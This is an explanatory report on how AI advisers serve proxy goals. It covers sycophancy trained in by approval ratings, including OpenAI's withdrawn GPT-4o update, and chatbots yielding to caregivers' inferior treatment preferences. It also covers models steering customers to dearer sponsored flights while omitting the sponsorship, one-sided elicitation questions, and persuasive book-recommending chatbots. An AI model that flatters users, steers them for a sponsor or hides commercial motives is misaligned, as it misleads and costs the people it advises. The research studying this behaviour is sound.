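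They applied the audit to public synthetic data from the health-cost study, after converting the cost score into a prediction of illness. The audit detected no overall error, but the score underestimated illness for about a third of the patient records and overestimated it for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in the underestimated third, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within that third, so both problems were present. Because the data imitates the old records, these results don't show how current products perform.

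All these checks need some record of the goal, or of something closer to it than the proxy. That record may exist only for some people, as in the bail study. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops methods for judging an algorithm on several outcomes at once, such as a patient's illnesses and costs, when some of those outcomes are missing for some people.

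Coston's test applies when nobody can observe the goal. The auditor lists several acceptable proxies and one outcome that the aid should not be predicting. The auditor then adjusts the aid's scores to fit each outcome and compares the size of its errors. The aid passes only if it predicts every acceptable proxy better than the forbidden outcome, by more than chance would explain.

Suppose an admissions model has an average error of 0.20 when predicting good grades, 0.22 when predicting employment and 0.24 when predicting gender. It passes the test if those differences are statistically reliable. If its error for gender were 0.21, it would fail, because it would predict gender better than employment. In Coston's own admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race. Failing is a reason to re-examine what the model has learned, but it doesn't prove the model is predicting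 race, since the test can miss a real difference. A model can also pass when the acceptable proxies are poor ones. If grades and employment both reflect family money, a model that mostly predicts family money could pass the test for gender.

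## What happens when an adviser is rewarded for approval or for sales?

Approval is an easy proxy to collect because chatbot users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down beneath an answer, and sales are just as easy to count. If a company trains or instructs an adviser to increase either, the adviser serves the user only as long as good advice also pleases her or earns the company money.

### Ratings given before the outcome

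OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a language model into ChatGPT. The model first learns from ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it answers a prompt, the company scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weights on these signals are therefore part of the chatbot's stated objective.

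Ratings can mislead if users give them before they know the outcome. Suppose Ana, the shop worker, asks a chatbot whether to start the training course. She is certain she would finish it and get the full payoff of 10. In fact, she has an even chance of finishing, and dropping out is worth −4, so starting the course is worth 3 on average, compared with 6 for the transfer. She rates the conversation as soon as it ends, based on how well she expects things to turn out.

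| What the chatbot does | What Ana expects when the chat ends | What she gets on average |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages her to start the course | 10 | 3 |
| Tells her the odds and recommends the transfer | 6 | 6 |

Training on these ratings would teach the chatbot to encourage Ana, even though she cares only about results. An honest answer lowers her expectations, and so lowers her rating. If she gave her rating a year later, the encouraging chatbot would average 3 and the honest one 6.

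Researchers call an adviser sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or of their interests.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so the episode doesn't show how much the clicks contributed.

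The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but a test that measures approval can't detect the harm from pursuing approval too hard. OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good, though none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

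In its first statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, on the company's community forum). The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings are good.

### Rating the outcome instead of the conversation

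One remedy is to let people rate advice after they know what it led to. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes two values that a rating might measure. Foresight value is the utility a person expects given her own prediction of what will happen, such as the 10 that Ana expects from the course. Hindsight value is the utility expected under a model of the world that the developer can keep independent of what the chatbot told her. The conversation can then affect the rating only through what she does next, and making her hopeful does not by itself raise the rating.

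Waiting a year for every rating would make training very slow, so the method simulates the consequences of the advice and shows them to the rater. *RLHS* gives a theoretical argument that ratings made with hindsight generally reduce misalignment and improve the user's utility.

The remedy depends on the simulation's accuracy. If it assumed that 80% of people like Ana finish the course, starting it would appear to be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2, more than the 6 from the transfer, and the ratings would again favour encouragement. Even in hindsight, a user also doesn't see what would have happened if she had chosen differently. A traveller who lands on time may give her booking assistant a good rating because she never learned that a similar flight cost half as much.

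### When a caregiver wants the wrong treatment

Current models still give in to users. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested this with 450 cases in which someone asks for advice about caring for an elderly parent, a child or a pet. Each case has an action that clinical guidance supports and an inferior one. One language model played the caregiver for up to five exchanges, and another judged whether each answer amounted to appropriate care.

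The first column of figures shows how often a model gave appropriate advice when the caregiver asked a neutral question. The other columns cover only those cases and show how often the model had given inappropriate advice by its fifth answer.

| Model | Appropriate first answer | Inappropriate by fifth answer, no preference voiced | Inappropriate by fifth answer, inferior preference voiced |
|---|---|---|---|
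| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Most of the models' failures came after an appropriate first answer, so a test with a single question would have missed them. Claude Sonnet 5 had given inappropriate advice in 7.1% of cases after one answer and in 42.0% after two. In one conversation, it maintained its medical objections to acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was only spitting up, but offered the medicine anyway.

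Following a preference can be right, because Tom's best decision depends on how much he minds the treatment. The caregivers' preferences differ from Tom's because they come from someone other than the patient, and because the researchers chose actions that the clinical sources establish as worse for that patient. The models' advice seemed to depend little on who was asking. In 112 of the eldercare cases, Mishra and colleagues had either the patient or the adult child voice the same inferior preference. The rate of inappropriate advice rose by 35.4 percentage points when the patient voiced it and by 33.4 when the child did, a difference well within chance. When a caregiver's preference led a model to its first inappropriate answer, only 12.6% of those answers included a question about the patient's own wishes or a suggestion to check them.

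Instructing the models to put the patient's care first reduced failures somewhat. In cases about children where the caregiver preferred an inferior option and also had a particular manner, such as being fearful or claiming to know the patient best, the instruction reduced Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 56.7% to 42.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 40.1% to 32.4%.

The table may exaggerate the effect. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations. In a matched subset, an inferior preference raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 20.0 and 16.7 percentage points in the trainees' ratings, compared with 46.7 in the automatic judge's. Real caregivers may also give up sooner than the simulated ones, which had instructions to keep asking. The judge rated the potential consequences of most failures as moderate or severe, but no real patient received the advice.

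### Does flattery change what people choose?

Bad advice harms a user only if it changes what she does. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30 that included investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing $3 with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once, discussed the choice with an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or discussed it with a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

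The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet it brought groups with opposing leanings, such as those who leaned towards sharing a lot and those who leaned towards sharing little, closer together by 0.22 standard deviations on average across the decisions. If flattery hardened people's views, these groups should have ended up further apart, as 82.3% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann had asked for predictions expected.

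Their explanation is that a flattering adviser can still be informative. A participant may hear three arguments for her view and one against it that is new to her. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. In tasks without one, nobody can tell whether the choices got better. People's choices can move closer together because everyone has learned something or because the same adviser has nudged everyone towards the same middle position.

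The more sycophantic chatbot doubled the bias in the arguments, to 59 percentage points, and brought people's choices together less than the ordinary one did. The gap between the groups was indistinguishable from the gap among people who had talked to nobody. So the extra flattery did affect choices, apparently by cancelling much of the influence an ordinary conversation would have had, but it didn't leave participants more extreme than if they had decided alone. By the same logic, a chatbot less flattering than the ordinary one might have helped them more, but the experiment didn't include one.

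Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that users don't always reward more flattery, although some liked OpenAI's withdrawn update. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already give close to the amount of validation that people like best. When they sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, they found no clear rise in sycophancy over time.

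*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied a single decision in more detail. Participants had a chance to win £97 and decided beforehand how much of it to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. The transcripts support the rating of sycophancy, since the chatbot affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of its conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers.

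Yet the advice made no significant difference to what people gave. On average, they gave £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. A modest effect is still possible, because the statistical evidence that the chatbot left donations unchanged was weak.

The chatbot's recommendations help explain the result. When the researchers asked the model directly to make the decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues attribute the difference to the model accommodating users' views. Whether that was a fault depends on the objective. If the aim was to help people act on their own values, moving towards their views may have been good advice, and counting affirming replies can't distinguish such advice from flattery.

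Other experiments have found effects that look more harmful. Conlon and Schwardmann describe one by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair the relationship than people whose chatbot was instructed not to be sycophantic. The experiment measured what people said they intended to do, and the comparison included no one without AI advice. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites work by Noshin and colleagues to report that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy. These results can all be true at once. A chatbot can tell people many useful things in a few minutes about an unfamiliar puzzle, but someone who describes a quarrel has usually supplied all the facts herself, so the chatbot may have little to add except its approval.

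None of the chatbots in the donation study had a result to promote. An adviser with something to sell does, and a chatbot with that kind of aim can be very effective. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) concludes that AI is more persuasive than expert humans, based on four preregistered experiments in which people held live text conversations with an AI or a human persuader.

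### A dearer flight with a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what language models do when the company that runs them would profit from worse advice. They made each model a flight-booking assistant and gave it a system prompt (standing instructions that an operator writes and the customer doesn't see) suggesting that it favour certain airlines because the company earned a commission on their tickets. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much. They tested 23 models and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

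Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen-3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

If the flights differ only in price, the more expensive sponsored one is a dominated option, like the heavy laptop. A mistake about the customer's interests could not explain recommending it, so the models' objective evidently included something besides those interests.

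Wu and colleagues worded the sponsorship as a suggestion, so that each model could decide how much weight to give it. The models differed widely, which suggests that they were not simply following their operator's wishes. Two reworded versions of the suggestion did not significantly change the results.

The models also treated rich and poor customers differently. The researchers conveyed a customer's status through details such as occupation. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of privileged customers and 48.6% of disadvantaged ones. The difference was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. When models reasoned before answering, the average rate rose by 17.5 points for privileged customers and fell by 9.0 points for disadvantaged ones, though the fall could be due to chance.

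### Weighing the customer against the company

To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues ran the test again with exact figures. They varied the commission from 1% to 20% of the ticket price and the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They then fitted this equation to each model's recommendations:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission

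The log-odds is a measure of probability that equals zero at 50% and rises as the model becomes more likely to recommend the sponsored flight. The first term, α, is the model's baseline tendency to recommend that flight. A large β means the model is less likely to recommend it when the extra cost is a larger share of the customer's wealth, and a large γ means the model is more likely to recommend it when the company would earn more.

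Suppose the flights cost $400 and $700. The extra $300 is 30% of the wealth of a customer with $1,000 and 0.15% of the wealth of one with $200,000. A model with a positive β will therefore recommend the cheaper flight to the poorer customer and may recommend the sponsor's flight to the richer one.

Most models had a moderate or strong baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. Most also responded to the customer's utility (β), and less consistently to the commission (γ). β was 2.57 and γ was 0.01 for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 0.81 and 0.35 for GPT-5.1 with reasoning. Both were slightly negative for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, whose baseline tendency was as high as any in the table. A low γ doesn't prove that a model gives profit no weight, because a model that already recommends the sponsored flight nearly every time has little room to recommend it more often when the commission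 rises.

This way of measuring the customer's utility makes steering rich people look almost harmless, because they lose little of their wealth, even though they get nothing in return. The models still recommended the more expensive ticket to poor customers, on average 21.4% of the time when the customer could afford only the cheaper one and 31.5% of the time when the customer could afford neither.

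### What the models left out

In another test, the customer asked to book a particular airline that was not sponsored, and Wu and colleagues checked whether the model mentioned a sponsored alternative and how it described it. They detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average, and the price in 21%. GPT-5.1 left out the sponsorship in 81% to 99% of cases, depending on the customer and the reasoning setting. Claude 4.5 Opus left it out in at least 95%, although it hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer had asked for.

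The most serious results concern payday loans, which are very expensive short-term loans. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the researchers had instructed the model in its system prompt to promote payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders in at most 1% of trials, while every other model tested did so in more than 60%.

All these figures describe models that now have successors, and they are a poor guide to how the successors behave. Larger models treated customers better in the Claude and Gemini families but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. Most models treated customers better when instructed to put them first, though GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight more with such instructions than without them.

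### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT now carries advertising, but under a different arrangement. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would soon begin testing ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test began in the United States on 9 February for logged-in adults on the free tier and on Go, the cheapest subscription. OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and by 11 August had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

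OpenAI states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It labels each ad as sponsored and separates it visually from the answer. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads she has responded to. During the test, OpenAI does not allow ads near topics such as health or politics.

Wu and colleagues put the sponsor's interests in the same instructions that produced the recommendation, so their figures don't show that ads bias ChatGPT's answers. The figures are more relevant to a travel site or shop whose own chatbot recommends products the business earns money from.

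OpenAI's claim that it keeps ads separate from answers is still a company's account of its own product. In March the company reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads. Those are measures of approval, and users who can't detect a bias will keep trusting the answers. An outsider could learn more by asking the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads and comparing the answers. Even if the answers were identical, a company that sells ads could earn more by keeping people in conversation longer, which is the incentive behind feeds that rank posts by engagement.

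### Asking the question that suits the sponsor

A sponsor can influence a recommendation even if the part of the system that makes it is unbiased. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with two pairs of headphones with equally good batteries. Pair B is much more comfortable, and pair A is much better in another respect, say sound. One buyer cares mostly about sound and would get a utility of 0.760 from A and 0.525 from B. Another cares mostly about comfort and would get 0.530 from A and 0.801 from B.

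If B's maker is the sponsor, the assistant can ask, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Both buyers truthfully answer comfort, because both care about it more than battery life. The recommender receives only this answer, so it chooses B for both. That is right for the buyer who wants comfort, but it leaves the other 0.235 worse off. A neutral question about comfort and sound would have distinguished the two buyers.

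Li tested the idea on 40 simulated shopping cases. The language model gpt-6-sol wrote a question, a simulated buyer answered it honestly, and a separate recommender that didn't know about the sponsorship picked a product.

| Instruction to the model that writes the question | Sponsored product chosen | Change in average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about a useful trade-off | 40% | – |
| Stay helpful, but the platform profits from one product | 40% | 0 |
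| Ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's | 70% | −0.055 |

Mentioning the platform's profit alone changed nothing. The harm came from an explicit instruction to ask a one-sided question, which made the result worse in 12 of the 40 cases and better in none. The lack of effect from mentioning profit contrasts with what Wu and colleagues found, but the evidence is limited because it comes from a single newer model on a different task.

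This kind of influence is hard to detect afterwards. Li had another model examine 20 of the conversations that began with a one-sided question. It rated the final recommendation as consistent with the buyer's answer in all 20, even though five of those recommendations had left the buyer worse off by more than 0.05. But it also flagged all 20 questions as leaving out part of the trade-off, so an auditor has to examine the questions as well as the recommendations. Asking a second, neutral question removed almost all of the loss.

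These buyers and their utilities were simulated, and all the products followed the same simple pattern. The experiment shows that selective questions can mislead a perfectly honest recommender. It is unknown whether any shopping assistant asks such questions.

### Do sponsored shoppers end up worse off?

The best evidence on how real people respond comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In two experiments, 2,012 regular readers of e-books picked a book from a large catalogue, expecting to receive it. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running one of five leading models. The chatbot either listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, or was instructed to persuade people to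 choose them.

In the table, detection is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion score zero. The last column shows how many fewer participants wanted to keep their book after the researchers told them about the sponsorship.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection | Fall in share keeping the book (percentage points) |
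|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | 1.2 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | 3.2 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about 5 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 5.0 |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about 5 |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing it to persuade people raised the share of sponsored choices by 38.8 percentage points compared with the search page. Warning people and labelling the books did not reduce that share by a statistically significant amount. As in the flight tests, the models usually persuaded people without lying. Adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly were the tactics most closely associated with a sponsored choice, and checking the chatbot's facts would have revealed little of this.

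The persuasion clearly steered participants' choices, but it is less clear that it left them worse off. Salvi and colleagues measured how much participants valued the book they had chosen by offering each of them $1 in its place. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the group, and none of the differences between groups was significant. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuasion genuinely convinced participants.

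However, the offer is a coarse measure of welfare because it detects only changes that move a book's value to the reader across $1. Suppose a reader would have chosen a book worth $3 to her, but the chatbot persuades her to choose one worth $1.50. She keeps the book in either case, so her $1.50 loss doesn't appear in the results. The experiment also had about 400 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

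Participants valued their book right after the chatbot had praised it and before they had read any of it, so the offer measured foresight value, as Ana's rating of her conversation did. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. They may have judged the book more accurately by then, or they may only have resented the manipulation. Asking them again after they had read the book would have been more informative.

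The choice of product also kept the possible loss small. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of recent years, and the sponsored books were a random sample of the catalogue, so they were on average as good as the others. The harm from steering depends on how many people it redirects and how much worse the sponsored option is for them. If a chatbot redirected 38.8% of shoppers to a book worth 50 cents less to them, the average loss per shopper would be 19 cents, compared with $116 if it redirected the same share to a flight that cost $300 more.

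Shoppers might resist more when so much money is involved. Salvi and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to expensive purchases or repeated use, and the flight tests had no real customers who could refuse. Salvi's experiments show that persuasive chatbots change people's choices when the stakes are low, and the flight tests show that models will recommend options that cost people a great deal. Neither has measured how real customers spending their own money respond to such costly recommendations.

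## How can an aid serve people whose goals differ or are unknown?

Even an aid with nothing to sell needs a figure for how much Tom minds the treatment to give him good advice. If nobody has asked him, the aid uses default values, which are the trade-offs it applies when a user has stated none. The clinic aid that recommends treatment above a probability of 0.1 has Rosa's values as its defaults, so it gives Tom advice that suits her.

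### Values that come with the aid

IBM's Watson for Oncology sorted cancer treatments into recommended, possible and not recommended. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, objects that it ranked them by how long patients were likely to survive. A terminally ill patient who would give up some months of life to avoid the side effects of chemotherapy got the same list as one who wanted to live as long as possible. Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, adds DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses for people with diabetes. It targets the blood sugar level that best protects the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Aiming for that level can push blood sugar dangerously low, and some patients care more about avoiding this than about tight control.

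McDougall objects that such values are the same for everyone and that they are hidden, so a doctor may mistake the top treatment for the right answer when it is only the best by one measure. She acknowledges the reply that doctor and patient can still discuss the list and choose a lower-ranked treatment, but she thinks this makes the patient's values secondary when they should determine the ranking. She calls for "value-flexible" AI, which would rank treatments by each patient's own goals and could prompt doctors to ask about those goals, which they often fail to do.

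*Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?* (2025) cites a similar argument by Birch and colleagues, who object to diagnostic software that applies one threshold to every patient. They think the software should either display the probability, which serves patients with any threshold, or apply each patient's own threshold. A clinic could learn that threshold from a questionnaire before the test, much as financial advisers ask investors how they feel about risk.

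Hatherley argues that value-flexible AI could do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. Patients' values change, so a profile of them based on old data may be out of date. A doctor may trust the profile over the patient's own account, or skip working out with the patient what the treatment is for. He would rather have doctors tell patients which values the system contains, and hold back the system's recommendation until the last stage of the consultation, after doctor and patient have discussed the options.

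This is a strong objection to software that guesses people's values from their records or social media posts, but a weaker one to software that applies a figure the doctor and patient have just agreed on, because they have to talk to agree on it.

Disclosure also has a weakness, because knowing an aid's objective isn't always enough to make its advice useful. According to the 2025 article, the threat from built-in values is negligible if the doctor knows what they are and engages responsibly with the patient. But in the clinic with three groups of patients, the aid built for Rosa was no use to Tom even if he knew its threshold. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes a similar case, in which Alice, who has cancer, prefers a longer life to a comfortable one because she wants to see her granddaughter born. Chemotherapy serves that wish only if it keeps her alive until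 the birth. To decide whether to follow an unexplained recommendation, her doctor therefore needs to know both that the aid maximises years of life and how long it predicts she will live.

It is unclear whether any of this improves real consultations. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes a review of 39 publications that were too varied to yield an overall estimate. In a second review, of 26 studies, patients often found AI decision aids understandable and useful, while clinicians worried about outdated information, bias and missing risk factors.

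### Do chatbots act on the values they are told?

A language model seems well suited to be a value-flexible aid, since a patient can tell it in a sentence what matters to her. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how much such a sentence changes the advice. It gave four models two case descriptions, one of a cancer patient on chemotherapy and one of a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each description ended with one of 13 statements. Twelve expressed a preference, such as caring more about quality of life than its length, and one reported no preference. In each of the 104 trials, the model made a recommendation and scored how aggressive the recommendation was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5.

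The sensitivity index is the change in that score when the patient states a preference, divided by 4, the largest change the scale allows. The last column covers the eight preferences that should clearly push treatment one way or the other.

| Model | Aggressiveness with no stated preference | Average sensitivity index | Moved in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 75% |
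| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 62.5% |

All four models acknowledged the patient's values whenever these were given, but their recommendations changed by only 0.13 to 0.27 of the possible range. A doctor who reads that the model has considered her patient's wishes therefore learns very little about whether those wishes affected the advice.

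The index somewhat understates how responsive the models were. A model that starts at 2 can drop by only one point, so its index can't exceed 0.25 however strongly a patient asks for gentler care. A small change can also be correct. Rosa and Tom, for example, want the same advice at a probability of 0.6, and Basu had no independent standard for how much each recommendation should have changed. The last column is therefore more worrying, since it shows models whose recommendations didn't change or changed in the wrong direction.

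Basu calls the study a pilot, and all these numbers are rough because it used only two cases and ran each trial once. The models also scored their own aggressiveness, and no clinician checked the scores.

He also tried six changes to the instructions, only on GPT-5.2 and the heart case. Two of them each raised the number of preferences that moved the model the right way from four out of eight to five. One had the model score every option against the patient's values, and the other had it state its own default values before and after reading the patient's. A third had it list the patient's values first, which made its recommendations slightly less responsive. None of the six changes had a statistically significant effect.

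One proposed remedy is to give each clinical AI system a label, called "Values In the Model", that reports how the system behaves on a library of test cases where values matter. According to *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, the label could show that a model usually makes the choice most insurers would make rather than the one most patients would. Basu argues that a label would need separate entries for different fields of medicine, because GPT-5.2's default score was 4 in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case. But with only one case from each field, the difference may have more to do with the two patients than with the fields.

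### Whose priorities do the models have?

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, used more cases and inferred the models' values from their recommendations. Their test, VALUEPRISM, has 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each, such as discharging a psychiatric patient or holding him against his will. Physician-reviewed labels show whether each option promotes, violates or does not affect each of four values: autonomy (the patient's wishes), beneficence (the patient's interests), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Twelve models each answered every case ten times, and 25 US physicians each answered every case once.

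To estimate priorities, the researchers coded the labels as +1, −1 and 0 and fitted this equation to each adviser's choices:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = sum over the four values of weight × (label of option 1 − label of option 2)

They then converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%. For the physicians as a group, autonomy's share was 43.7%. Eight of the models were no further from the group's priorities than individual physicians often were. For the other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro), autonomy's share was between 6.1% and 12.8%.

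These shares depend heavily on the labels. When eight physicians relabelled the options, the order of all four values stayed the same for only two of the twelve models. The comparison with physicians changed less, and mostly the same models remained far from the group. The physicians were volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, so other doctors might have different priorities.

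As in Basu's study, the models' explanations covered more considerations than their decisions reflected. They usually discussed values on both sides of a dilemma, but in 82% of the cases the median model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. When the researchers reversed the value-laden sentences in the case descriptions, three models changed their recommendations 23% of the time, compared with 3% when they saw the same case again. So the models do respond to values, but they usually keep the same recommendation, which may sometimes be right because the medical facts can outweigh a change in wishes.

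The physicians disagreed far more. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option, and the models were no less consistent on those cases. Consistency is not a fault in a single adviser, but Chandak and colleagues are concerned that when one model advises everybody, patients lose the different perspectives they could get by seeing another doctor. A model that varied its answers at random to imitate the physicians' disagreement wouldn't help patients either, as the clinic's numbers show.

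### One recommendation for a mixed group

Suppose every patient in the clinic has a 0.2 probability of disease. Half are like Rosa, who loses 1 from treatment, and half are like Tom, who loses 4. Untreated disease still causes a loss of 10, so the expected loss without treatment is 2 for everyone. The aid can't distinguish the two groups, and all the patients follow its advice.

| What the aid does | Loss for patients like Rosa | Loss for patients like Tom | Average loss | Larger of the two regrets |
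|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends treatment to all | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Recommends treatment to a random half | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Recommends treatment to nobody | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Asks each patient first | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

An aid that keeps Rosa's values as its defaults recommends treatment for everybody, at an average loss of 2.5. A fixed default is reasonable when nearly all users share its values, or when few have a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, the range where the default matters.

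A developer who knows how many patients there are of each kind can instead choose the recommendation with the lowest average loss. In this example, that is no treatment, with an average loss of 2. If more than two thirds of the patients were like Rosa, treatment would have the lowest average loss. Averaging makes sense when the aid can't ask patients about their goals and the developer has good data on what patients want. It also requires a unit of loss to mean the same for Tom as for Rosa, and it always favours one group at the other's expense.

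Minimax regret is a rule for when nobody knows how common each kind of patient is. It picks the recommendation whose largest possible regret is smallest. Treating a patient like Tom costs him 2 more than his best option, while leaving a patient like Rosa untreated costs her only 1 more than hers, so the rule recommends no treatment. (If the aid may choose at random, treating one patient in three would reduce the largest average regret to 0.67, but few patients would want a lottery to decide their treatment.)

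The rule is sensible for a new drug that no patient has tried. But it ignores any information the developer has about how common each goal is. If 99% of patients are like Rosa, it still recommends no treatment, with an average loss of 2 instead of 1.03. The rule also depends heavily on which goals the developer considers possible. If there might be one patient for whom untreated disease is a loss of 30 and treatment a loss of 1, leaving that patient untreated has a regret of 6 − 1 = 5, and the rule switches to treating everybody.

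### What a question is worth

Asking first reduces the average loss to 1.5, which is 0.5 less than the best the aid can do without asking. In general,

value of asking = lowest average loss with one recommendation for all − average of each patient's own lowest loss

Asking about the patient's goal supplies missing information, as a forecast does, and its value has the same form. Asking is worthwhile if the time and trouble for the patient and the clinic amount to less than 0.5.

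In this mixed group, asking patients about their goals has value only when the forecast probability is between 0.1 and 0.4, and that value peaks at 0.75 when the probability is 0.25. An efficient aid would therefore estimate the risk first and question only the patients whose answers could change its advice. McDougall wants patients' values to come first, but the two ideas are compatible if the aid doesn't show its forecast until the patient has answered.

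Patients may also give the wrong answer. If one in five patients of each kind answered like the other kind, the average loss would be 1.8 and asking would be worth only 0.2. If more than one in three did, the aid would do better to ignore the answers. A vague question such as "Do you mind side effects?" can cause this error, since Rosa and Tom might both say yes. Asking how likely the disease would have to be before patients would take the drug would be better, because the answer is the treatment threshold. The wording also has to be neutral, since a sponsor can choose questions that favour its own product.

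### Learning from what people choose

Many people can't put a number on how much they dislike a treatment, and they may not want to answer questions from every piece of software they use. Their past choices can provide the same information. Inverse reinforcement learning, a method that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell developed in a 2000 paper, infers the goal that would explain a person's behaviour. If a patient refused the drug when his probability of disease was 0.2, accepted it at 0.5, and chose correctly both times, his loss from treatment is between 2 and 5.

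People don't always choose correctly, so the method needs a model of their mistakes. A common one makes mistakes rarer the more they cost. For a patient with a treatment loss of c and a probability of disease p, it could be

probability of accepting treatment = 1 / (1 + e^−(10p − c))

At p = 0.2, this gives a patient like Rosa a 27% chance of refusing treatment and a patient like Tom an 88% chance. After one refusal in the mixed clinic, the probability that the patient is like Tom rises from 50% to 77%. A second refusal raises it to 91%. Using one past choice from each patient would reduce the average loss from 2 to about 1.75, half the reduction that asking would achieve.

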